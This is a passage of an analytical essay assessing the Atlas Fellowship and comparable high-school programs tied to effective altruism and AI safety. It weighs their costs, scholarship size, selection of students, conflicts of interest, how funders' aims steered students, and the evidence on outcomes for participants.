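This is a maximum, since Atlas had promised awards for "up to" 500 finalists and fellows had to apply for project money. It also leaves out the cost of instructors, premises and flights. Allowing for those, the alumnus estimated $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow. Atlas's tax filing for 2022 implies about $73,000 per participant, so the estimate was somewhat high.

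The alumnus then compared Atlas with the Against Malaria Foundation and wrote that the cost of one fellow could save more than 20 lives, and the scholarship alone more than ten. GiveWell, a nonprofit that estimates how much good charities do per dollar, put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at $5,500, based on averages for 2021. At that price, the $80,000 to $90,000 cost of a fellow would save about 15 or 16 lives, and the $50,000 scholarship would save nine. The alumnus may have had an older figure in mind, such as GiveWell's 2020 estimate of $4,500 a life for nets distributed in Guinea, which gives 18 to 20 lives for a fellow and 11 for the scholarship.

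The same test applies to cheap programs. The $300,000 that Non-Trivial spent on its two programs in 2026 could have saved about 55 lives if spent on bed nets. The comparison is more useful for judging the disputed part of the award. Cutting the scholarship from $50,000 to the $5,000 that the alumnus favored would have freed $45,000 per fellow, enough to save eight lives. The larger award was therefore worth paying only if the extra money did more good per fellow than that. In practice, Open Philanthropy would probably have spent any savings on other work against global catastrophic risks rather than on nets.

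### Would $5,000 have attracted the same students?

The alumnus guessed that $25,000 would have attracted 80–90% of the same applicants, and thought that even $5,000 might have attracted just as many good applicants if students could spend it however they liked.

When a reader asked for evidence, the alumnus named three cheaper schemes: Non-Trivial, with its $500 scholarships; Emergent Ventures, which gives grants to people with ambitious projects; and Stripe Atlas, an unrelated service for starting companies. Stripe Atlas had attracted able teenagers while offering them almost no money. The reader replied that there was no evidence about whom Non-Trivial's $500 had attracted, that most Emergent Ventures grants were closer to $10,000 than $1,000, and that young founders might not be the people the Atlas Fellowship wanted.

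The reader would also have cut the award, to between $10,000 and $30,000, but admitted having no good data. Several fellowships for young adults, including Thiel's, offered sums comparable to Atlas's, and smaller awards often covered a shorter period. The reader was confident only that the size of the award made some difference.

Nobody in the discussion had measured that difference, and counting the lost applicants would not have been enough, because it also matters who they are. Lumiere Education says, without giving a source, that 7,000 people applied to Atlas in 2022. If that figure and the alumnus's guess about $25,000 are both right, halving the award would have lost Atlas 700 to 1,400 applicants. If they were a random selection, Atlas could have replaced any lost winners with students almost as good. But the strongest applicants tend to have the most other offers, and there were only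 about 100 winners, so in the worst case Atlas could have lost all of them.

Even if the losses are random, the best award size depends on how much good the program does. If contributions follow the same 80/20 Pareto distribution as before and Atlas can identify the best 100 applicants, losing 10–20% of applicants at random lowers the combined contribution of those 100 by 9–17%. Halving the award lowers the cost per fellow by 34%, from $73,000 to $48,000.

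This is an excellent trade if the program is worth only what it costs, but if it is worth ten times its cost, losing 9% of the value is worse than paying the extra 34%. The two options are equally good when the program is worth somewhere between two and four times its cost. The defender who hoped for more than $500 million of value from Atlas, about 60 times what it spent in 2022, therefore had reason to prefer the large award, while someone who thought Atlas was barely worth running had reason to reduce it. Some of the disagreement over the $50,000 was about how much good a fellow was likely to do.

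The alumnus had also heard that many fellows came from families who could easily pay for college. If rich students are harder to tempt, the case for $5,000 awards is weaker. But able students also come for reasons other than money. SPARC pays nothing, yet according to its appeal on Manifund, three students at a recent camp had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

One Atlas finalist suggested varying the award by country, with perhaps $20,000 for students in most of the world and $10,000 for those in countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain. Atlas had done the opposite in India. The finalist's plan would give more money to the students it would help most, instead of using it to tempt rich students, who would benefit least.

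Another defense was that $50,000 overstated the cost, because fellows were slow to collect the money. But Atlas still owed it to them. At 5% interest, a four-year delay reduces the cost of a $50,000 promise to about $41,000, which is eight times what the alumnus proposed.

Atlas could have tested the effect of the award's size by advertising $5,000 in some countries and $50,000 in similar ones, then comparing how many applicants did well on its puzzles. The cut to $10,000 in 2023 was a poorer test because by then Atlas was better known and had lowered its minimum age.

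### Applicants who only want the money

People had worried about large awards before the alumnus's post. In 2022 another EA Forum user warned that easy money was starting to attract people who pretended to care about the movement's causes. The user had heard of applicants who boasted of winning grants this way, and of Discord servers where people discussed how to game the selection process. The user cited Atlas as an example of a program whose prize was larger than most adults' yearly income.

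The user admitted that this was hearsay and thought sincere applicants still far outnumbered the others. The user opposed the obvious remedies, such as funding fewer young people or testing applicants for agreement with the movement, but had no solution.

The argument does not depend on those anecdotes. A larger award can fill a program with pretenders even if the program's interviewers are good at spotting them. Suppose a program accepts 10% of sincere applicants and mistakenly accepts 2% of pretenders. With 1,000 sincere applicants and 500 pretenders, it accepts 100 sincere students and 10 pretenders, so about 9% of its students are pretending. If a bigger award attracts 5,000 pretenders and the same number of sincere applicants, the program accepts 100 pretenders, and they make up half of its students.

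An Atlas co-founder replied that the scholarship was only for education, but readers pointed to the lump-sum option. One argued that someone willing to lie in an application was unlikely to obey an instruction about spending. Another said that $50,000 was more than their household had earned in a year, and that many of their classmates would have worked extremely hard for it. Strict rules would not have removed the temptation either, because a family that was already going to pay $50,000 in tuition would be $50,000 richer if a scholarship covered it.

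Atlas had some protection against applicants who faked an interest in AI, since pretending to care wouldn't help them solve a hard puzzle. But a program that does not test for commitment will admit some students who have none. This was a bigger problem for Open Philanthropy than for Atlas, which had not made career changes its aim.

*The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics*, a post on the same forum, argued that pretenders could take control of nearly everything in the movement, which would be worse than their wasting half its money. They would seek power, conceal information and drive sincere people away, the post predicted, as self-interested managers do in large companies. One reader replied that saying the right words does not get anyone much money, because funders want to see results before they give more.

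That reply does not apply to Atlas, which promised fellows the full $50,000 before they had produced any results. The author's argument does not fit Atlas well either, because a 17-year-old with a scholarship does not manage anyone or decide who gets grants. A few insincere fellows would have wasted some money but would not have gained control of anything.

Some students may instead talk themselves into beliefs that seem likely to win funding. *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* argues that generous funding gave people an outside incentive to become longtermists and made motivated reasoning more likely. An interviewer can't detect this, because the student is not lying. A smaller award reduces the incentive to pretend or to deceive oneself.

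A program can also wait to award money until students have done some work. In Leaf and Non-Trivial's *Do you know exceptional high school students?*, Non-Trivial advertises "$10,000 scholarships", which are as large as Atlas's in 2023. But only a few fellows win one, and they must first complete a project. Three such scholarships cost $30,000, while giving one to each of the 137 fellows in 2026 would have cost $1.37 million.

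### What each program costs per student

| Program | Format | Guaranteed cash | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, 2022 | 11-day camp | $50,000 | About $73,000 |
| Atlas, 2023 | 9- to 11-day camp | $10,000 | About $51,000 |
| ESPR, early years | Two-week camp | None | About $4,250 |
| SPARC, 2026 | 11-day camp | None | $3,300–5,000 |
| Non-Trivial, 2026 | Two online programs | None | About $550 per completion |
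| Leaf, 2026 | Five-week online course | None (most parents pay tuition) | About $110 per certificate |

The other camps are the fairest comparison for Atlas. The figure for ESPR comes from Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality*, which describes a grant of $340,000 over two years for about 40 students each summer. The camp may have had other income.

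The scholarship explains only part of the difference. Atlas's other expenses were $39,000 per student in 2023, so it would have cost about $44,000 per student even with the $5,000 award that the alumnus wanted. Atlas needed a much cheaper camp as well as a smaller award to come close to SPARC's cost. Its 2022 spending could in theory have paid for about 1,600 places at $5,000 each, but providing them would have taken more than 50 volunteer-run camps of SPARC's size.

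Online courses are cheaper still. Leaf and Non-Trivial reported that Non-Trivial's two programs cost about $300,000 in 2026. That is roughly $550 for each of the 542 completions, but this average understates the cost of a fellowship, in which each student has a mentor. If all the fellows also finished the shorter program, the cost per person was about $720.

The $300,000 may also leave out some shared expenses, since Non-Trivial had earlier sought about $1 million for its core operations in 2026. In the same appeal, it estimated that it could take 100 more fellows in 2025 with another $360,000. That is $3,600 per fellow, which is probably a better guide to the cost of a mentored place and is about a twentieth of what Atlas spent per student in 2022.

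Leaf's figure covers only the direct costs of teaching each group, and families paid more than that in tuition. Leaf also found a cheap way to give its best students extra help. After its main courses in the summer of 2025, it invited about 1% of the original applicants to a follow-up program, where they developed 35 project proposals at a cost of about $142 per student. This approach lets a program see how students perform before deciding whom to spend more on.

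At these prices, a program can break even if very few students change their career plans because of it. If each additional career is again worth $1 million, Atlas in 2022 needed about one in 14 fellows to enter one because of the program. Non-Trivial needs one in 278 at $3,600 per fellow, or one in about 1,800 at $550 per completion. An effect that small could easily be real, but a survey of a few hundred alumni could not detect it.

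Open Philanthropy's own estimates suggested that Non-Trivial met "OP's cost-effectiveness bar for this kind of outreach work", according to its lead grantmaker for the program, who wanted others to fund it. Non-Trivial attributed the loss of its main funding to Good Ventures' decision to stop funding high-school programs altogether. This makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy ended its support because it was unhappy with the program's results.

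### What the number of applications can show

Non-Trivial received more than 25,000 applications within a year of launching its first fellowship, more than three times the figure that Lumiere gives for Atlas. Its $500 scholarship did not prevent it from becoming popular. But McIntyre also offered prizes, so applicants could hope for much more than $500.

Publicity can also matter more than money, so a well-known program with a small award might easily attract more applicants than an unknown one with a large award. Leaf received ten times as many applications in early 2024 as it had the previous autumn, without paying students. It credited a better product and website, as well as the former student's TikTok video. Non-Trivial had a newsletter with more than 110,000 subscribers by late 2023. Atlas had far less time to become known, even though it extended its deadline by a week, to April 17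 (Atlas Fellowship, 2022).

A large pool may contain few exceptional students. Only about one in 190 of Non-Trivial's 2024 applicants reached the top score band on its puzzles. In the winter of 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial had almost the same number of applicants and accepted similar shares. Yet Leaf reported that its accepted students averaged the 91st percentile for adults on its puzzle tests, while Non-Trivial's median was close to the 99.9th. Non-Trivial's scholarships may have helped attract stronger students, but Leaf also selects for altruism and honesty, and a few low scores lower an average more than a median.

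Non-Trivial seems to have attracted very able students when it was paying them $500 each, which is some evidence that small awards can do so. According to Non-Trivial, the 37 fellows from 2023 who reported SAT scores averaged 1564 out of 1600, slightly above the Harvard average of 1550. But only about a quarter of that year's graduates are included in that average, and they may have been the ones with the best scores. The SAT also can't distinguish a very good student from a one-in-10,000 student, because both may score close to the maximum.

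The programs also offered different things, so a student might want a summer camp but not an online project, whatever the award. Even if both attracted the same people, the camp might do more for them.

Harris's experience at Leaf gives some reason to doubt that it would. He later concluded that some of the most promising students at his 2023 camp in Oxford had already been through Leaf's online courses or Non-Trivial's fellowship. He judged that these cheaper programs had identified those students and been about as valuable to them as the camp. However, he was describing only some of about 50 students, and his camp was not Atlas.

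## The case against: weak oversight, advantaged students and persuading the young

A $5,000 scholarship would have made Atlas cheaper, but it would not have resolved some of its critics' complaints. They asked who was checking staff spending and why so many places seemed to go to students who were already advantaged. Some also doubted that adults with strong views about the future should try to shape the careers of 16-year-olds.

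### Spending and the coffee table

The SPARC alumnus who questioned the $50,000 awards also asked Atlas to respond to rumors among its fellows. Atlas had reportedly spent $10,000 on a coffee table. Staff supposedly kept no list of what they had ordered, so a stolen laptop might go unnoticed. A contractor had quoted one of the founders as saying they didn't believe in budgets.

Readers discussed the table most. One looked up IKEA's coffee tables, which cost between $16 and $150, and calculated that if finding a cheaper table took 20 minutes, the purchase made sense only for someone whose time was worth $30,000 an hour. The head of Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, then said that the table was partly an art piece and had cost about $2,200, and that Lightcone had bought it from Atlas at list price a few months earlier. If so, Atlas probably got back roughly what it had paid.

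Even at $10,000, the table would have cost about 0.1% of what Atlas spent in 2022. Atlas's spending on staff, buildings and travel was a much better target for criticism. Outsiders argued about the table because, in February 2023, they probably could not yet see a tax return for the first summer.

The other two rumors got less complete answers. Someone who had seen Atlas's storerooms said they looked reasonably well stocked, which does not show whether anyone was keeping records. Lightcone's head did not know where the remark about budgets came from but defended the attitude behind it. During a hotel renovation, Lightcone's contractors had kept calling its staff about small decisions for fear of going over budget. Lightcone then told some new contractors to treat the budget as unlimited and to check in only before spending more than $15,000 on something they hadn't discussed. The work went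 faster, and Lightcone's head thought the policy had been worth it overall, though the renovation went somewhat over budget. Lightcone had kept more detailed accounts since FTX collapsed.

This reasoning is sound when checking a purchase costs more than it could save. A manager whose time is worth $200 an hour should not spend an hour saving $50. But it doesn't justify failing to keep records, which take little time and let a donor see afterward where the money went.

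Another defender wanted critics to leave Atlas alone for a few years, arguing that it had only about four staff, that investors do not usually inspect a start-up's furniture, and that the program would soon have measurable results. But a fellow who had worked for Atlas thought nobody could judge it for perhaps 5 to 10 years. Investors can at least watch a start-up's sales while they wait. If the fellow was right, Atlas's spending was one of the few things outsiders could have checked in the meantime.

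The alumnus also asked whether Atlas had used its grants for other purposes, because Atlas had paid for a workshop for LessWrong readers. Open Philanthropy's first grant was for a summer program and scholarships, which would not obviously cover a workshop like this. But its December 2022 grant was for general support, and Atlas had other donors. The workshop would be evidence of misuse only if Atlas paid for it from the first grant, and there appears to be no public record of which money it used.

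### The conflict of interest

The alumnus also repeated a more serious charge, a rumor that the Open Philanthropy employee who investigated the first grant had a personal connection to one of Atlas's founders. The forum's moderators obscured that part of the post. Another commenter wrote that there was an indirect connection, and believed the employee had since handed the grant to a colleague, very likely for that reason.

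Open Philanthropy's communications officer replied that the investigator had followed its policy on disclosing relationships. Its decision-makers had reviewed the disclosure during grantmaking and approved the investigator to keep working on the grant.

This answers the suspicion that the investigator hid something from Open Philanthropy, but it does not show that the investigator was impartial. An investigator who fully discloses a connection can still be too generous, and those who make the final decision depend on the evidence the investigator gathers.

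That evidence must have been mostly about the founders, because Atlas had not yet run its program. In a small community, the people who know a founder's abilities best are often friends, former colleagues or friends of friends. Excluding all of them would lose useful information, so a common compromise is to hear from them but have someone without such ties make the recommendation. Open Philanthropy did not say whether it had considered this.

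The FTX Future Fund also backed Atlas, but this is weak evidence that the program could attract money on its merits, because the fund's chief executive already knew this kind of camp through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's two later grants would be better evidence if a different employee investigated them, but it has apparently not said who investigated them.

Readers disagreed about how openly to discuss such connections. Some thought the collapse of FTX had shown the danger of keeping quiet about them. Others thought a public forum was the wrong place to examine people's private lives, and one suggested a team that would check for conflicts and tell only those who needed to know. Another wanted organizations in the movement to publish specific conflict-of-interest policies. Such policies would have helped here, because outsiders could have compared Open Philanthropy's conduct with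 its rules without learning anything about the individuals.

### Which students won places

Atlas called itself a talent search, and the alumnus thought this implied finding students from poor families or neglected communities. But many fellows seemed to have come through mathematics and science olympiads, and other programs already knew about the best competitors there.

An Atlas finalist who otherwise wanted the program to continue thought the application favored students from elite schools. Atlas asked for unusual arguments instead of polished essays, but in the finalist's experience applicants still had to present their ideas in a way that matched how Atlas's staff thought, much as American college applicants learn to write for admissions officers. Students at expensive schools get more practice at this.

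Even a request for unusual arguments favors some applicants, such as those who read LessWrong and know roughly what kind the selectors enjoy. A student who has spent years learning to give teachers the expected answer may be just as clever but not know this. Atlas's puzzles reduced this advantage but probably did not remove it.

One fellow disputed the alumnus's claim that many fellows had parents who could easily pay for college, and cited a poll by Atlas co-founder Jonas Vollmer. Vollmer had asked which fellows would benefit from a full college scholarship, and between 50 and 60 had answered.

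| Answer | Fellows | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Parents were already paying for everything | 7 | 12–14% |
| Already had a full scholarship | 9 | 15–18% |
| A full scholarship would help their career or reduce their loans | 36 | 60–72% |
| Could attend a better college if money were no concern | 23 | 38–46% |

The alumnus objected that fellows had a reason to say yes if they thought there was even a 1% chance that Atlas would offer them full scholarships. The fellow doubted that anyone would lie for that chance, but agreed that people who could not afford college were more likely to answer.

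The result could have been very different if everyone had answered. If Vollmer polled all 111 participants from 2022, 51 to 61 of them did not respond. If none of the non-respondents had parents who were paying for everything, the true share was 7 out of 111, or 6%. If all of them did, it was as high as 61%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the poll cannot rule out that a large minority, or even a majority, had parents who were paying for everything.

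The question was also a poor measure of advantage. A full scholarship would help almost any student who had to pay something, including one whose parents could comfortably contribute. Some of the nine with full scholarships may have come from rich families and won them for ability. A family can also be well off by its own country's standards but unable to pay for an American university. Many of the fellow's friends who had doubts about the cost were international students.

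The same fellow counted 12 acquaintances who could not easily afford college and 5 who could. One had taken a full scholarship elsewhere instead of paying for an Ivy League university. Another had spent months deciding about MIT because of the cost. These cases show that the money mattered to some fellows, but 17 acquaintances of one person are not a random sample. Atlas could have settled the question by comparing the family incomes of fellows, finalists and rejected applicants, but it does not seem to have published such figures.

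Whether advantage matters depends on what the program is for. One defender argued that people's earnings tend to resemble their parents', so if earnings indicate how much good someone can do, a program should want privileged students too. This makes some sense for a funder that cares only about later careers, but less for a talent search, because a student with olympiad medals, a good school and rich parents would probably have done well anyway. Another commenter listed the possible criticism that talented Americans are not neglected, and that richer or more prestigious employers would eventually outbid Atlas for them.

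A smaller scholarship would waste less money on students who did not need it, but the same students might still win the places and get the mentors and introductions. Changing who gets in would require recruiting in different places. One skeptic suggested a worldwide search focused on regions that other programs ignored, and thought Atlas India was a good start. Atlas did not choose only Americans, but an international group can still consist mostly of students from the best schools in each country.

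### What students heard and what funders wanted

Atlas said in 2023 that it selected students for rationality, intelligence and agency, not shared values, and did not aim to change their career plans, but funders described its purpose differently.

| Program | What it told students | What its main funder wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | They would learn to reason about the world and, Atlas hoped, find important problems its staff had missed | The grants would help students pursue "impactful careers" and enlarge the community working on global catastrophic risks |
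| Non-Trivial | They could start solving the world's most pressing problems and needed no background in effective altruism | The grants would support young people interested in such problems and enlarge the same community |

Good Ventures described the purpose of the first Atlas grant more broadly, as growing the community of people working "to improve the long-run future". In their 2023 job advertisement, Non-Trivial's staff likewise called building such a community their mission.

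These aims can coexist. Suppose a good course on reasoning covers ten large problems, and a tenth of the students decide to work on AI or pandemics. The funder gets some of the careers it hoped for, and the students have still made up their own minds. Similarly, a chemical company that sponsors a university course hopes to hire a few of the graduates, but the course can still teach all of them chemistry honestly.

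The aims conflict when a student thinks carefully and reaches a conclusion the funder would not have paid for. A fellow might decide that malaria is more important than AI, or prefer to study medieval history. By Atlas's stated standard, the summer could still have been a success, but it would not have added anyone to the community Open Philanthropy wanted to enlarge. If a program's next grant depends on how many students join that community, its staff have a reason to push students to join. Atlas received most of its 2023 income from Open Philanthropy.

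Staff can push without making a single bad argument, for instance by choosing the speakers. Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is a serious danger. Suppose also that a randomly chosen expert would be worried 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Hearing that such an expert is worried should raise the student's estimate to 25%:

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

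But if the program invites only worried experts, the student will meet one whether or not the danger is real. The speaker's worry is then no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10% unless the arguments themselves are convincing. Atlas taught its fellows the Bayesian reasoning needed to notice this, but they also needed to know how Atlas had chosen the speakers and what its funder hoped for.

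Atlas was open about part of this. It said in its FAQ that effective altruism and the rationality community had inspired it, although it hoped to go beyond both, and that its staff were interested in risks from AI, pandemics and geopolitical instability. It also named Open Philanthropy as its funder on its website, but described it only as "a large philanthropic organization in the US". Applicants could have found the purpose of the grants on Open Philanthropy's own site, but few 16-year-olds would have thought to look. Atlas could have told all of them in one sentence on the application form.

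Outside critics make a harsher accusation against the movement as a whole. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* cites a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who found that effective altruists told the public and new recruits about global poverty while a core group concentrated on AI and other futuristic concerns. Atlas and Non-Trivial did not hide their interest in AI. The main omission from their material for students was that their largest funder was paying to build a community.

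The students' age makes this more delicate. Non-Trivial told donors in its review of 2024 that it reached high-school students before they faced "option-constraining decisions", such as what to study at university. That is a good reason to offer advice early, but it also means that bad advice may lead students to choose the wrong degree before they have had much chance to hear other views.

### Accounts from former fellows

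*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a feature in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine 34th Street Magazine, includes two former Atlas fellows' accounts of being persuaded. One attended a class where AI alignment researchers talked about their work. He heard that only about 100 people worldwide were researching AI safety, while thousands were working to make AI more capable. He left convinced that alignment was a serious problem and now researches a way of attacking language models through their instructions.

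The other fellow had also been through Non-Trivial. He felt that its worksheets "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and recalled trying to convert others to AI safety when he returned as a facilitator. He still does alignment research and lives in a house with other people in the field, so his choice of words is harder to dismiss as hostility, though he may have meant it partly as a joke. The magazine does not date his fellowship, so he may have used the worksheets before Non-Trivial revised them in 2024.

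A former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto told 34th Street Magazine that she found it hard to present the movement's ideas without implying that members should choose their careers accordingly. She resigned, saying, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt." Her members were university students, older than most Atlas fellows, and a club is easier to leave than a residential camp.

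In the most troubling account, a fellow whom the magazine calls Alice said that an instructor took her into another room on the last night of the program, while other students were singing karaoke and playing ping-pong. He was worried that she was in an "echo chamber" because she called herself a feminist, and he argued that biological differences might explain why men were more successful in activities based on logic. He set a timer and told her she could leave when it rang. She was crying by then, but she stayed to argue.

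According to Alice, the instructor supported his case with a study that found people born in November were unusually likely to become professional soccer players, and he suggested a biological cause. The usual explanation for such patterns is social. Youth teams group children by age, so those born just after the cutoff are the oldest and biggest in their group and get more attention from coaches. The example therefore suggests that people can differ in success without differing in natural ability, which was closer to Alice's side of the argument.

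Alice also said that three men had challenged her beliefs during the program, at least one of whom was another student. This is one person's account, and the magazine includes no response from Atlas or the instructor. If it is accurate, the instructor did roughly the opposite of what Atlas later promised, which was to help students clarify their own values without trying to change them.

The president of Penn's effective altruism club told the magazine that the movement encourages people to consider any idea, however unusual, if the speaker offers evidence and argues in good faith. That rule works best between equals who can end the conversation whenever they like. An instructor has authority over a student, and a timer does not remove that authority. Many youth organizations forbid staff to be alone with a minor out of sight of others. The magazine does not give Alice's age, and Atlas's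 rules on staff being alone with minors do not appear to be public. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2021 that badly run programs could harm young people.

Alice also objected to the choice of AI as a cause. She thought it frightened rich white men because it was the only danger that threatened them too. That may partly explain why some donors care about the subject, but people can worry about a danger for selfish reasons and still be right about it. Her point is a better argument for including people with different experiences in deciding which problems a program teaches than for leaving out AI.

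### Coverage in the press

Established news outlets seem to have written very little about these programs. In the Washington Post article *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*, Tiku (2022) mentioned that the Future Fund had given millions of dollars to a fellowship for high-school students. This was almost certainly Atlas, but Tiku did not name it or discuss what it did.

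The Post covered student recruitment again the next summer, in an article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The article was about universities and named none of the programs for teenagers. It reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing people to work against dangerous AI, and that student organizers could receive up to $80,000 a year. An Open Philanthropy employee replied on the EA Forum that the half-billion figure covered all of the organization's AI spending over eight years, and that less than 5% of it, or under $25 million, had gone to activities for students. The employee added that organizers received the $80,000 only if they worked full-time in an expensive city.

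Some of the criticism in that article would also apply to programs for teenagers. Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford class on human extinction, worried that people in AI safety relied on comments in their own online forums instead of review by outside experts. A 16-year-old who has doubts at a summer camp can mostly ask only the instructors, while a Stanford student can at least ask a professor.

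34th Street Magazine went further than the larger outlets by naming both Atlas and Non-Trivial and interviewing people who had attended them. It reported that Atlas chose its 100 fellows in 2022 from over 4,000 applicants, while Lumiere Education puts the number at over 7,000. Other mentions, such as the notice on Marginal Revolution and the article by a school whose pupils had won places, were closer to publicity.

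Most of the debate therefore took place on the movement's own forums, where many participants had a personal stake. Atlas had turned down the alumnus who started the main dispute. Several of its defenders had accepted its money, and one had worked for it. Few parents or teachers took part. Fellows who disliked the program and lost interest in the movement had little reason to post there, and some may have been afraid to speak at all. The magazine gave Alice a pseudonym because she had faced a backlash for criticizing effective altruism and feared more.

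## What is known of the effect on participants

The Atlas Fellowship anonymously surveyed its 111 fellows from 2022 right after the summer program and again several months later, and more than 80% responded. It reported that respondents rated the program 9 out of 10 both times, for overall satisfaction and for how likely they were to recommend it to friends.

The missing answers probably matter little. If 89 fellows gave an average of 9 and the other 22 would all have given 5, the overall average would still be 8.2. Most fellows clearly enjoyed themselves, but that is to be expected of teenagers who had just won $50,000 and a free summer program.

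Students rate Non-Trivial and Leaf about equally highly. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Non-Trivial's review of 2024, and those for 2026 come from Leaf and Non-Trivial.

| Program | Likelihood to recommend (out of 10) | Good use of time (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, 2022 | 9 | Not reported |
| Non-Trivial fellowship, 2023 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Non-Trivial fellowship, 2024 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Non-Trivial fellowship, 2026 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
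| Non-Trivial foundations program, 2026 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Leaf, winter 2026 | 8.6 | Not reported |
| Leaf, summer 2026 | 8.7 | Not reported |

Atlas spent about $73,000 on each student in 2022 and Leaf spends about $110 per certificate, yet their students were almost equally keen to recommend them, so a funder can learn little from the recommendation scores.

More specific questions are slightly more useful. In 2024, Non-Trivial's fellows gave a score of 9.0 when asked whether the program had helped them take action, but only 7.5 when asked whether they expected to stay in touch with friends made there. The second score was up from 6.3 the year before, but a residential camp probably still has the advantage in helping participants form friendships.

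### Habits of reasoning

Atlas also asked fellows, before the program and several months after it, how often they used certain techniques in everyday life. These included noticing their own confusion, adjusting their confidence in a belief, and looking for the crux of a disagreement (the point that would change someone's mind if it turned out differently). The median fellow went from using them about once a month to about once a week.

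This is better evidence than a satisfaction score because it compares fellows with their earlier selves. But students who have never heard of a crux can't easily remember looking for one, so learning the word could raise their answers even if they argued exactly as before. Fellows also knew which answer their instructors hoped for. Atlas had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from fellows being several months older.

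Atlas does not appear to have published a direct test of how well fellows judge their own knowledge. It could have asked fellows and similar students to put probabilities on 50 factual statements, then checked whether about 80% of the statements they rated 80% likely were true.

The organizers thought the summer had been transformative for 30% of fellows, or roughly 33 people. Some of them had learned mathematics, programming or AI safety faster. Some said adults had taken their arguments seriously for the first time, and others had made lasting friends. These are real benefits, but few are the career changes Open Philanthropy was paying for. At Atlas's 2022 spending, they cost nearly $250,000 for each transformed fellow.

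Vollmer later said that Atlas had succeeded less than he had hoped. Even without figures, his judgment deserves more weight than this early enthusiasm because he had little to gain by admitting it.

### Fellows' own accounts

The Atlas Fellowship published several fellows' accounts on its website. One wrote that the classes on advanced AI had inspired work on a proposal for an international agency to verify AI systems, and that the proposal became part of a report for the United Nations office on disaster risk. Another called the summer "among the most valuable 10 days of my life". Atlas chose which accounts to publish, so they may not reflect the typical fellow's experience.

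Participants' accounts are more informative when they include what the person would otherwise have done. A member of the team that won Non-Trivial's 2023 competition wrote that they had been interested in cybersecurity and finance, but now planned to work on AI safety. The student was still in high school and had not yet started a career, but credited the fellowship with the change in plans.

In Leaf's winter 2026 courses, 82.5% of students said their views on the world's most pressing problems had shifted. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the change in their career plans at 5.1 on average, up from 4.7 for the previous group. Leaf thought the average rose partly because fewer students had arrived committed to one degree.

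A student can say that their views have shifted after a very small change. Leaf's summer 2025 students rated how much they would prioritize various causes, both before and after the course, which gives some idea of the size:

| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI | 3.29 | 3.61 |
| Pandemics and other biological risks | 2.97 | 3.53 |
| Nuclear security | 3.03 | 3.20 |
| Human rights | 4.14 | 3.92 |
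| Poverty and health in poorer countries | 3.95 | 3.77 |

On average, students' priorities shifted modestly toward existential risks, but even after the course they gave human rights and global poverty higher priority than AI. Individual answers varied widely, and only 119 of the 367 students Leaf taught that summer completed the final survey.

In the survey, Leaf participants also rated their agreement that someone trying to do good should follow the evidence even when they would emotionally prefer another option. Agreement barely changed, mainly because most participants already agreed before the course, when the average was about 6 out of 7.

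### Reports of harm

Leaf and Non-Trivial say that nobody in the 2026 foundations program reported harm from its content, its ideology or other people, either on a feedback form or on an anonymous form. When nobody in a group of n people reports a problem, a rough upper limit on the true rate is 3/n. If all 417 students who finished had filled in a form, the limit would be 0.7%, or about three students.

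That calculation assumes that every harmed student would report it. If only one in five would, the limit rises to 3.6%, or about 15 students. Another 115 students did not finish and may never have seen a final form. Some harm also takes time to recognize. For example, a student might later regret a degree they chose because of something they heard at 16.

After the 2022 camp, Leaf found "anecdotal evidence" that some of the known risks of working with high-school students had materialized, including signs that some students felt overwhelmed.

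A program for older participants had a clearer problem. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* describes a free six-month program in 2022–23 for university students and early-career professionals. Although average satisfaction was 9.6 out of 10, higher than any score for the teenage programs, three of the 21 participants reported difficult experiences with an organizer, who they felt had pushed the ideas of effective altruism too hard. These experiences made them less inclined to engage with the movement.

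### What alumni went on to do

Leaf and Non-Trivial have tracked what more than 500 recent alumni did after the programs. These alumni have written dozens of publications, drafted AI legislation that became state law, won medals at science olympiads and founded nonprofits that work in several countries.

More than 40 participants have a named role at an organization concerned with effective altruism or AI safety. These include research groups such as Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, and MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced ones. Others are student groups at universities such as Oxford and Berkeley. A role can therefore mean a full-time job, a few months of training or helping to run a club.

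Among alumni who reported a university, more than half attend an Ivy League college or one of the world's top ten. Non-Trivial's older figures show how hard this is to interpret. Of the fellows from 2024 who had been admitted to a university, 43% were going to one in that group, compared with 20% of students who had done only the shorter program. But Non-Trivial had picked the fellows because they looked stronger, and their average SAT score was higher (1558 compared with 1533). The groups were also small, at 37 and 20 people, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 47 percentage points.

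The 500 alumni may not be typical either. People with a job title and a publication are easier to find than people who quietly lost interest, and Leaf and Non-Trivial do not appear to have explained how they chose whom to trace. The 40 alumni with such a role are 8% of the 500, but Leaf alone had more than 3,000 course alumni on its mailing list after the summer of 2025. If none of the untraced alumni had such a role, the share would be at most 1.3%.

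Surveys can also mislead, because former students with good news may be more likely to reply. Non-Trivial sent a survey to 454 former students, and 164 (36%) replied. Suppose 45 of the 454 (10%) were working on existential risk, and 36 of them replied, along with 128 of the other 409. The share among respondents would be 22%, more than twice the true figure.

The complete list of outcomes from an internship trial at Leaf is more mixed than a list of highlights would be. From December 2023, Leaf arranged internships for six students, mostly from its Oxford camp. By the following May, one internship was a clear success, one seemed to have left the host organization slightly worse off, one had stopped or paused early, one had never started, and two were just beginning.

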